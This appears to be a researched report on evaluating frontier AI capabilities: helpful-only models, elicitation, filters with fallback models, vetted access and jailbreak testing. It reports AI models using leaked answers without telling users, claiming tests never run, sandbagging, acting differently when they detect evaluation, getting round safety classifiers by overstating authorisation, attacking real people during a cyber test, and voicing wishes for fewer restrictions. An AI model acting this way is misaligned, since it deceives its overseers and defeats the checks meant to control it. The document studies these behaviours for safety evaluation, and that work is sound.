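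A helpful-only version can differ from the released model in more than its refusals. The red teamers found order-of-magnitude errors, figures that turned out to be guesses, and optimistic plans that the model revised only when challenged. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the ordinary Mythos 5.1 too, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, tests of that version understate how useful the released model would be to someone who got past its safeguards.

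One response is to test many snapshots and keep the best result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes testing several helpful-only snapshots, several with full safety training, and the release candidate. Some did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted every score that any snapshot had achieved. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability somewhat, but in a safety test that is better than understating it.

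### A ceiling depends on the effort behind it

Removing refusals doesn't by itself reveal the most a model can do, because performance also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists common methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

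Even the number of attempts affects the measured success rate. A model that solves a task on 20% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. The 67% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can check which attempt worked, and the 20% figure to one who can't.

A capability ceiling is the best performance a model can reach at a stated level of elicitation with safeguards absent. The level must be stated because performance can depend heavily on it. In Anthropic's testing, an experimental scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one automated test of AI research, compared with the standard scaffold. None of the 16 Anthropic employees in an internal survey thought the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job with current or near-future scaffolding,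 but some felt it might already be close if given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools.

A test without refusals gives a lower bound on what the model could do with more effort. If the model solves a task once, it is capable of the task, and a user with better tools could presumably do at least as well. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the tester may have given the model a poor prompt or stopped it too early.

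A model's successes set a lower bound on its ability only if it solved the tasks itself. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions could be found in the test environment, such as in a newer copy of the same software. The model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A tester who counted those answers as successes would have overestimated its ability to program.

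Establishing an upper bound on a model's capability takes a longer argument. The testers would need to show that their elicitation was at least as good as anything the people they worry about could manage, including further training if those people could obtain the model's parameters. They would want to see performance level off as they added computing time, attempts and tools, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out doesn't establish an upper bound. They would also have to allow for better scaffolds that someone might build after the test.

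Developers often try to shorten this argument by testing an easier task that anyone would have to be able to do before doing the dangerous one. If the model can't do the easier task even with good elicitation, it can't do the dangerous one either. Anthropic calls these tests "rule-out" evaluations. They work well until a model passes, because passing doesn't show whether it can also do the harder task. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set for ruling out dangerous autonomy in AI research. Anthropic then relied mainly on the staff survey and on qualitative impressions of the model's work, and it repeated an earlier warning that confidently ruling out its thresholds was becoming more difficult.

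Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the higher biological threshold also rests partly on judgment. It cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist today, but they describe how it performed with particular people and tools, and a better scaffold might reduce some of the weaknesses.

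### What the European code requires

The European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI includes several of these ideas. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign to test their most capable models with at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation. The techniques must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, such as sandbagging. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to each risk, and the tools and scaffolding expected in ordinary use.

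The chapter also says that evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They should also have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that might make the model seem less able than it is. Developers must separately test how well their safety measures work, including under attack. They therefore have to estimate both C and r, and can't offer a high refusal rate as proof of low ability.

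Several of these duties leave room for interpretation. The words "if it exists" mean that a developer doesn't have to build a helpful-only version, and a company without one could find it hard to show how much refusals had lowered its scores. The chapter doesn't define sufficient elicitation numerically, although it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A small company could meet the rule about matching misusers by testing what a criminal with modest skills could do with the model, without measuring the most that a well-funded state could do with it.

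Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation requirements with the reported practices of eight developers. Those practices include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

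### Sandbagging

A refusal shows up in the transcript, but a model that sandbags attempts the task and fails on purpose. The tester counts this as an ordinary failure and underestimates the model's ability. In the running example, the model failed 30 of the tasks it attempted. If all of those failures might have been deliberate, the upper limit on its ability rises from 70% to 100%. Testing a helpful-only version doesn't solve this, because training a model to comply with requests doesn't guarantee that it does its best.

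Anthropic checked for sandbagging in its tests of Mythos 5.1 with what it calls a "lightweight black-box audit". It randomly sampled 500 transcripts of the helpful-only version on automated biology tests and 300 of Mythos 5.1 on automated cyber tests. A grader model rated each one from 0 to 10 for signs that the model had considered sandbagging or done it. No transcript scored above 1 for sandbagging. One helpful-only transcript scored above 2 on a separate rating for strange behaviour in general, but the model had made a formatting error in a tool call and then produced gibberish, which didn't look deliberate. Anthropic concluded that it had generally seen no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

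If the grader could recognise every case, finding none in 500 random transcripts would make a true rate above about 0.6% unlikely, and finding none in 300 would do the same for a rate above about 1%. But the audit was "black-box", meaning that it used only what the model wrote. The grader might catch a model that reasons openly about failing or makes an absurd mistake, but a model that quietly chose a slightly worse method would look like one that didn't know any better. The audit also covered only automated tests, and its biology half used the helpful-only version, so we can't infer from it whether the released model would hold back on the same questions.

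The same system card gives evidence that the written record leaves things out. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot. In one, the model reported that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, but it had run no tests, and the readout of its internal activity described the claim as invented. In other cases, the model represented a caveat as important but left it out of its answer. These cases are not sandbagging, and such readouts can be wrong. But a model that can omit a caveat without any sign of it in its text could in principle omit a better answer the same way.

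Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company. I think these scores most likely reflect what the model can do, or come close. The audit alone can't establish that, and a negative result will be weaker evidence for future models that are better at keeping things out of their written reasoning.

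### Awareness of the test

Test awareness is a separate problem from sandbagging. A model can detect that it is being tested and still perform as well as it can, but if it behaves differently under test, the results may be misleading even when it isn't deliberately hiding its ability.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports from that work that Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. The 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief.

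There is some evidence about that last step. The central figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which internal readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, which was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These audits tested conduct, not hazardous ability. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much, and without that the percentages can't be used to correct a score.

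A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its behavior more than its awareness of being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its performance substantially, and correct and wrong descriptions had opposite effects.

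This may help explain an apparently conflicting result. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release model, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Because the line also revealed roughly what the benchmark was measuring, the newer model may simply have made better use of the hint.

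Test awareness can also make a model more willing to do harm. In Anthropic's internal readouts, Mythos 5.1 sometimes seemed to treat a situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious example, an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the cyber test it was working on. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real.

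These effects can move a model's measured score closer to its true ability or further from it. A model that believes a dangerous request is fictional may refuse less, which lowers r and brings its score closer to its true ability, but also makes it look less cautious than it would be with real users. A model might try less hard if it guesses that the test will decide whether its developer releases it, which would lower a. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more prevalent than the company believes. A more useful experiment for capability testing would be to give a helpful-only model the same hazardous tasks with different cues about their purpose, and record refusals and failures separately. If only the refusals changed, the tester could correct for them with the formula above. If the failures changed too, the score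 would depend on what the model thought the test was for, and the tester would have to treat the higher result as the better estimate of what it can do.

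## Vetted access to the same model with fewer safeguards

Developers mostly keep helpful-only models to themselves, but some offer outsiders controlled relaxation, lifting certain safeguards for people they have vetted and leaving the others in force. Security firms and biologists want this access for their work, and it also makes a filter's effect easier to measure. When the same model is tested with and without a filter, a large difference in score almost certainly comes from the filter, which isn't true of a comparison with a helpful-only version.

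The main example is Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical parameters that Anthropic released in September 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted individuals and organisations can get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released a successor pair on November 9, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two products as one underlying model with different safeguards.

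### What Anthropic lifts and what it leaves

Fable's extra filters cover cybersecurity and biology. The cyber filter works in two stages. First, a probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cyber. A separate language model then uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second stage on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated red teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because those make large-scale abuse possible.

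The filters cover a lot of ordinary professional work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research and high-risk cyber tasks such as exploit writing and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). In a revised system card for Fable 5, the first model in the series, Anthropic describes a safeguard on a third area, the development of frontier language models. This safeguard also hands flagged requests to one of the company's less capable Opus models.

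Anthropic relaxes safeguards for vetted users one field at a time. Its Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology filters, and its Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cyber filters. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only the life sciences programme included it, and Anthropic pointed security teams to Claude Opus 5 until the cyber programme added the new model. By November the cyber programme covered Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

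Even users approved for a field can't get help with everything in it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into tiers, including prohibited uses, high-risk dual-use work and benign work. Fable blocks the first two for the general public. Anthropic says the dual-use block applies "at general access", which implies that verified users can do dual-use work but still can't get help with prohibited uses.

Mythos 5.1 also keeps its refusal training. Anthropic tested this in Claude Code, its coding agent, with 61 malicious requests and 61 dual-use or harmless ones, running each request ten times without the extra safeguards. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 85.7%. A helpful-only model would have complied with nearly all of them. However, the model's training failed to stop about 59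 of the 610 malicious runs in Claude Code (9.7%).

Mythos is far from a helpful-only model, as a test of influence campaigns shows. Anthropic had models run deceptive political campaigns for several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms that sometimes banned their accounts. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 got median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part. A tester with vetted access to Mythos would have recorded no ability, even though the underlying model was close to the top of the scale.

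The three versions compare as follows:

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Vetted people and organisations | Anthropic and some outside testers |
| Refusal training | Full | Full | Reduced |
| Cyber and biology filters | On | Relaxed in the user's field | Off |

Vetted and public access can also differ in their system instructions. On clearly harmful requests in seven languages, the model replied harmlessly 94.7% of the time with no system instructions and 99.5% of the time with the ones Anthropic uses on its own website. A security firm that builds a tool on Mythos writes its own instructions, so it may get a somewhat more permissive model than the public does, even in areas unrelated to its vetting.

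### What a fallback does to a score

When Fable's filters flag a request, on most interfaces an older model answers in its place. For Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 4.8 takes the cyber requests, and for Fable 5.2 Opus 5 takes the biology ones. The earlier formula for refusals needs only a small change to cover this. Let f be the share of tasks that go to the fallback, w the fallback's success rate on those tasks, and b the success rate the stronger model would have had on them. Leaving refusals aside, the observed score and the underlying ability are

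S = (1 − f)a + fw

C = (1 − f)a + fb

so the score understates ability by

C − S = f(b − w)

Suppose again that a model faces 100 tasks. A filter flags 40 of them, and the fallback solves 10 of those. The stronger model solves 30 of the other 60, so the score is 40%. If the stronger model would have solved 24 of the flagged tasks, its ability is 54%, and the loss is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.25), or 14 points. If a block has no fallback, w is zero and the loss is fb, as it was for a refusal.

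The 40% looks better than the 30% a tester would get if the model refused those 40 tasks, but it contains no more information about the stronger model. If the logs record which model answered, a tester can work out f and w, but the stronger model's success rate on the flagged tasks is still unknown, so its overall success rate could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the logs don't record the switch, the tester may not realise that the data comes from two models.

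Two testers can also get different scores for the same product. Anthropic says most Claude applications switch to the fallback automatically, but that customers who use Fable 5.2 through the API have to configure it themselves. In the example, a tester who had configured it would report 40%, and one who hadn't would presumably have requests blocked and report 30%.

Evaluators with vetted access can measure b directly by giving the flagged tasks to Mythos, but few outsiders will be able to do this. Anthropic says it is tightening the security requirements for external testing as its models become more capable, and that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on. This rule may not apply to all outside evaluators, because Anthropic also says it gives some of them versions without harmlessness training. Evaluators who must keep the classifiers on can test the product that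 the public gets, but they have to rely on Anthropic's figures for the model without them.

How much a fallback matters depends on both parts of the formula, so a frequent fallback can make no difference. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Opus 4.8 took over in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and in roughly half of the coding runs. But attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of those Fable handled. These rates are imprecise because they are based on one and four successful attacks respectively, but there is clearly no large gap between b and w here.

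The effect of a rare fallback on a benchmark score can be hard to distinguish from chance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. A filter that flagged only 2% of the tasks would produce this 0.7-point gap if the fallback scored 35 points lower on them. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce it, and Anthropic doesn't give a cause.

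Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests it ran. Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, and the company didn't publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. In these tests f is close to 1, so the formula reduces to S = w, and a cyber benchmark run on Fable 5.1 effectively measures Opus 4.8.

The same arithmetic explains why people disagree about how intrusive the filters are. Suppose they trigger in 5% of sessions. If each session is one task, the average loss across all users is at most five percentage points, even if the fallback fails every time. But security work isn't spread evenly over users, so someone who analyses malware for a living may trigger the filters throughout the day, while most people never will.

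### Cyber results with the filters off

Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 through the API with safeguards off. It says this condition is the most relevant for judging risk and reflects what people with cyber access to Mythos can use.

ExploitBench is a public benchmark built on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must build a working attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 flags for progress, from small steps such as triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic ran five trials per vulnerability in each of two conditions, for a total of 410 runs. Mythos 5.1 reached the final stage in 222 runs (54%).

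In one condition, the model got a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the test software prompted it to keep trying if it stopped before reaching either a full exploit or the limit of 300 turns. The average number of flags rose from 11.80 to 12.61 with this prompting. So a small part of what looked like a limit on ability was the model stopping too soon, which is neither refusal nor inability, and an automatic message was enough to correct this.

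In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147 of the browser, and ran five trials on each. Mythos 5.1 turned a crash into a full exploit in 245 of the 250 trials, but the test environment left out some of the browser's defences, including the process sandbox, which confines a successful attack. An attacker targeting a real user would have to defeat those as well. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in version 148.

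In a third test, which Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz after the Google project it draws on, the model is not given a known flaw. It has to find a vulnerability in a fully patched copy of an open-source project and then exploit it as far as it can. The test covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects.

| Test and measure | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
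| OSS-Fuzz: took full control | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 98.0% or more | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |

Mythos 5.1 took full control of about 2% of targets (17 of roughly 830) when it had to start from nothing, compared with 98% when it started with a Firefox crash. The software and defences differed between the tests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but anyone who quotes the 98% should mention that the model already had a crash to work from.

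The table also shows that the three models are about equally good at finding flaws and differ mainly in exploiting them, so the loss from a fallback depends on the task. A developer looking for bugs in source code might lose very little if Opus 5 answered in place of Mythos, but someone trying to write a full Firefox exploit would lose about 46 points. Fable's actual cyber fallback is Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to that model, so the loss on Fable 5.1 is probably at least as large.

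These scores came from a model that still had its refusal training, which could have hidden some of its ability. In the Firefox test, at most five of 250 trials can have ended in refusal, because the other 245 succeeded. The same model refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code. Presumably it doesn't treat a structured exercise on a patched browser as malicious. If so, its refusals depend heavily on how a task is presented. Refusals could have hidden much more on ExploitBench, since any of the 188 runs that fell short could in principle include one. Anthropic also ran that test with the benchmark's standard software instead of its own, so better elicitation might raise the score.

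The November models did better again. In CVE Rediscovery, a test covering 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. On another cyber benchmark, CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. OpenAI's cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a test of the same name, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank the two companies.

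A model might have read about published flaws during training, so reports of new bugs are useful evidence. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who said that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of Firefox. Anthropic also says that an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Neither report is independent evidence, because Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and Anthropic made the second report public, but both are consistent with the benchmark results.

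Anthropic's cyber fallback has not kept pace with these gains. Flagged cyber requests went to Opus 4.8 in September and still did in November. By then Opus 5.5 was available and, with its safeguards off, had beaten Mythos 5.1 on both of those cyber tests. In the formula, b rises with each release while w stays the same. Each time Anthropic improves the model, a defender whose requests get flagged therefore falls further behind one with vetted access, even if the filter doesn't change. An attacker whose requests get flagged also falls further behind, which is the purpose of the arrangement.

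### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first models in the series, in June 2026, three months before Fable 5.1. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both ended on June 12, after a US export-control directive. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that both models returned on July 1. The article traced the controls to a jailbreak technique, which a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked "in over 99% of cases".

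The suspension covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's more restricted product. This posed a different kind of risk to defenders than an oversensitive filter does. A security team that had built its work around either model lost access to it for almost three weeks because of what someone else had done with a prompt.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, and how reassuring it is depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts against one filter aren't independent, and the provider can close an account that keeps triggering it, so the real chance of success might be much lower.

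Anthropic has since published a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a technique by how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By September, Anthropic had seen no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and it said this was still true of Fable 5. The technique that led to the June directive therefore wasn't critical by the company's own standard. The government acted anyway, which gives developers a strong reason to make their filters broad.

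Outside testers tried to get past the filters on Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers broke a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced an exploit, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the steps that made it a weapon. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing usable as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

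The filters performed well, but these results don't show what someone with more time or a better second model could do. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable exploits unaided. If so, the testers who succeeded gained little from Fable that they couldn't have got from those models.

### The defenders' complaint

Many of the people the filters stop are doing defensive work. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a post by the security software vendor Pixee, describes early testing by Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. In Lee's testing, Fable 5 automatically handed routine defensive work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, detection and forensics. People do this work during or after an attack, when a weaker answer can have serious consequences. It also looks like attacking, because an investigator has to handle the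 intruder's code and reconstruct what it did.

Defenders argue first that filters hinder honest users more than attackers. A defender usually says what the job is, since hiding it would only make the answer worse, while an attacker has every reason to hide it. The Trajectory Labs sessions fit this pattern, because the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective and let through harmless-looking fragments of the same job. But the fragments produced very little. The sessions therefore show that filters hinder defenders, but not that attackers can get useful help by hiding their purpose.

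Defenders who can't get help from Fable can also download an open-weight model, which runs without the provider's filter or any monitoring by the developer. The defender then works with a less capable tool, and the developer loses both the customer and any chance to notice misuse. Attackers have the same option, so a filter's protective value is the difference between what the model could do for an attacker without the filter and what the attacker can get from the next best source. This is b − w again, with w now standing for the best unfiltered alternative. As that alternative improves, the filter protects less but continues to burden legitimate users.

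Developers reply that they can't lift the filter for defenders alone when attackers type the same words, as a security team and a thief might with the mail-server request. A refusal delays the defender's work or makes it somewhat worse, whereas a mistaken answer could help an attacker break into many other people's systems. Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber abilities had grown, and that its classifiers will keep blocking some benign work as a result.

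That reply is strongest for exploit writing, where Mythos 5.1 is far ahead of Opus 5. It is weaker for incident response and bug finding, because the stronger model gives attackers less additional help there or the work itself is of little use to them. A single margin for all of cybersecurity is hard to justify on these numbers, and Anthropic has been moving away from one.

### Narrower filters and verification

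The main change in Fable 5.1 was to let anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies ship. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. For example, a firm may want to check software it has bought.

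The OSS-Fuzz results support this choice. If Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5.1 does, letting Fable 5.1 look for them gives attackers little they couldn't already get from a widely available model. Fable 5.1 also blocked much less purely defensive coding, such as patching known flaws, than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further, producing about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's own products. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two fields, these percentages imply that cyber accounted for roughly three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

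However, a fall in blocks doesn't show that the filter is making fewer mistakes, because the count would drop if it stopped catching harmless forensics or if it started missing attacks. To tell these apart, someone would have to judge a sample of the requests that Fable 5.1 would have blocked and Fable 5.2 let through. Anthropic did something similar for Fable 5.1, using a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions from real traffic and then checking how many the filter blocked. That measure is more informative for defenders, although it depends on what the grading model classifies as defensive.

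Verification is meant for work that legitimate users need to do but others could use to cause harm. Narrower filters can't help with such work. Verification relies on facts from outside the conversation, which matters because the model is a poor judge of claims made inside it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. If the model alone decided who was a legitimate tester, people could often gain access just by claiming to be one.

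In internal use, Anthropic's monitoring also caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no sign of a goal of its own. They are still a problem for a system that relies on an outer filter to restrain a model that would otherwise comply, because a capable agent can work around the filter to finish a task.

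Verification establishes who holds an account and perhaps what their employer does, but it can't guarantee what they will ask for later or that nobody will steal their password. It also favours people who can easily prove their role. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model more than a large security company does, but find it harder to document their role.

Anthropic also lets some customers use Mythos without joining the cyber programme, by restricting the task instead of the person. Claude Security, which is available to any Claude Enterprise customer, uses Mythos to scan the customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a human to review. Customers get much of the model's skill at finding flaws, but the product has no open-ended chat in which they could ask for an exploit. It doesn't help incident responders, whose work rarely fits a fixed scan,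 or anyone without an enterprise contract.

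## How models behave after refusal training is removed

A helpful-only model is a good stand-in for the ordinary model only if the two differ just in how often they refuse. If learning to comply also changed how hard the model tries, how well it judges a plan or how readily it agrees with people, testers have to work out how much of its score applies to the ordinary model. The evidence suggests that helpful-only models do differ in these ways, some much more than others.

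### Five existing helpful-only models

The most detailed evidence comes from *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from two AI safety research programmes, MATS and Anthropic Fellows. The researchers began with five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were open-weight Qwen models: Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and an "abliterated" copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose refusals had been suppressed by directly altering its parameters.

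The researchers gave each model a public set of harmful requests and then asked it about its answers. They also asked eight open-ended questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour after narrow training. In other tests, a user expressed delusions, a system instruction told the model to refuse harmful requests, or the model had a reason to do badly at arithmetic.

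| Failing | Where it stood out |
|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | Jinx (often), Sonnet 4 (much more rarely), altered Qwen3.5 |
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 to some extent |
| Regret after complying | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agreement with delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, altered Qwen3.5 |
| Helping despite an instruction to refuse | Most of the models |
| More sandbagging than the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |

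These failings don't always occur together. Jinx was the most badly misaligned model but complied with almost every harmful request, while Sonnet 4.5 kept some of its refusals but didn't stand out for misalignment. Testers therefore can't predict which of these problems a model will have just from knowing that it is "helpful-only".

Jinx's misaligned responses were often extreme. They suggested dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally included made-up system instructions to ignore human laws and values. Sonnet 4 mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could help users better. The researchers think it is natural for a model to learn this preference from training against refusals, but they warn that it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

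Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 would answer a harmful request and then, if the user asked about the answer, often call it inappropriate. They had apparently learned to comply while still classifying such answers as wrong to give. A Qwen model lost much of its ability to recognise harm when Orgad and colleagues impaired its refusals, so whether a model can still recognise harm depends on the model and on how it was changed.

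Most of these models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system instruction explicitly told them to refuse, although they could obey other system instructions. A model that simply followed instructions would have refused, so this result supports a possibility the researchers had raised, that such models just have broken refusals. It also means testers can't run a clean experiment in which the same parameters refuse or comply depending only on the instructions.

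Removing refusals doesn't always give full access to a model's knowledge, as tests of Qwen models showed. Ordinary Qwen models are trained to avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The altered Qwen3.5 no longer refused questions on these topics, and Jinx still refused some, but both often gave extremely pro-Party answers that played down human rights concerns, especially when asked in Chinese. Results may well differ for questions about biology or software, but a tester can't assume that a fluent reply is the best one the model could give.

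Some changes were unrelated to harm. In one test, a user described something painful, such as a breakup or a bereavement, and then asked an unrelated question. Ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy before or after answering, whereas many helpful-only models answered the question and ignored the painful event. In one of the models the researchers trained themselves, a system instruction that stressed compassion partly restored the warmth.

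The sandbagging test used simple arithmetic. The system instructions gave the model a goal, and other information suggested that doing well on the arithmetic would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their ordinary versions, or less often.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the setup as an evaluation and rejected it, while the helpful-only version put its assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The helpful-only version may therefore sandbag more because it is too obedient, and a capability test that gives it no competing goal might never trigger this behaviour. But test software often includes long instructions, so a tester would want to check that none of them gives the model a reason to do badly.

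### What training to comply adds

Developers haven't published how they made most of these models, so the researchers couldn't tell what caused the differences between them. The researchers therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. These versions had many of the same failings, often expressing regret, agreeing too readily with users and ignoring instructions to refuse. They also showed some misalignment, which generally increased as training went on. Haiku was subtly misaligned and often said it wanted greater capabilities, but it only occasionally said something highly inappropriate unprompted.

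Any further training can disturb a model, so this result needed a control. The researchers repeated part of the training with the same amount of harmless data in place of the examples of compliance. These models rarely complied with harmful requests, and the researchers saw no egregious emergent misalignment. The content of the examples therefore seems to matter, and further training alone can't explain the effect. The control doesn't show which feature of the examples is responsible. Examples from different sources produced different amounts of misalignment, so training a model to comply doesn't have a single, predictable side effect.

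Training the models to have a consistent helpful-only character reduced most of these failings. However, the models still often validated delusions, sometimes sandbagged, and occasionally described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants. They also behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first.

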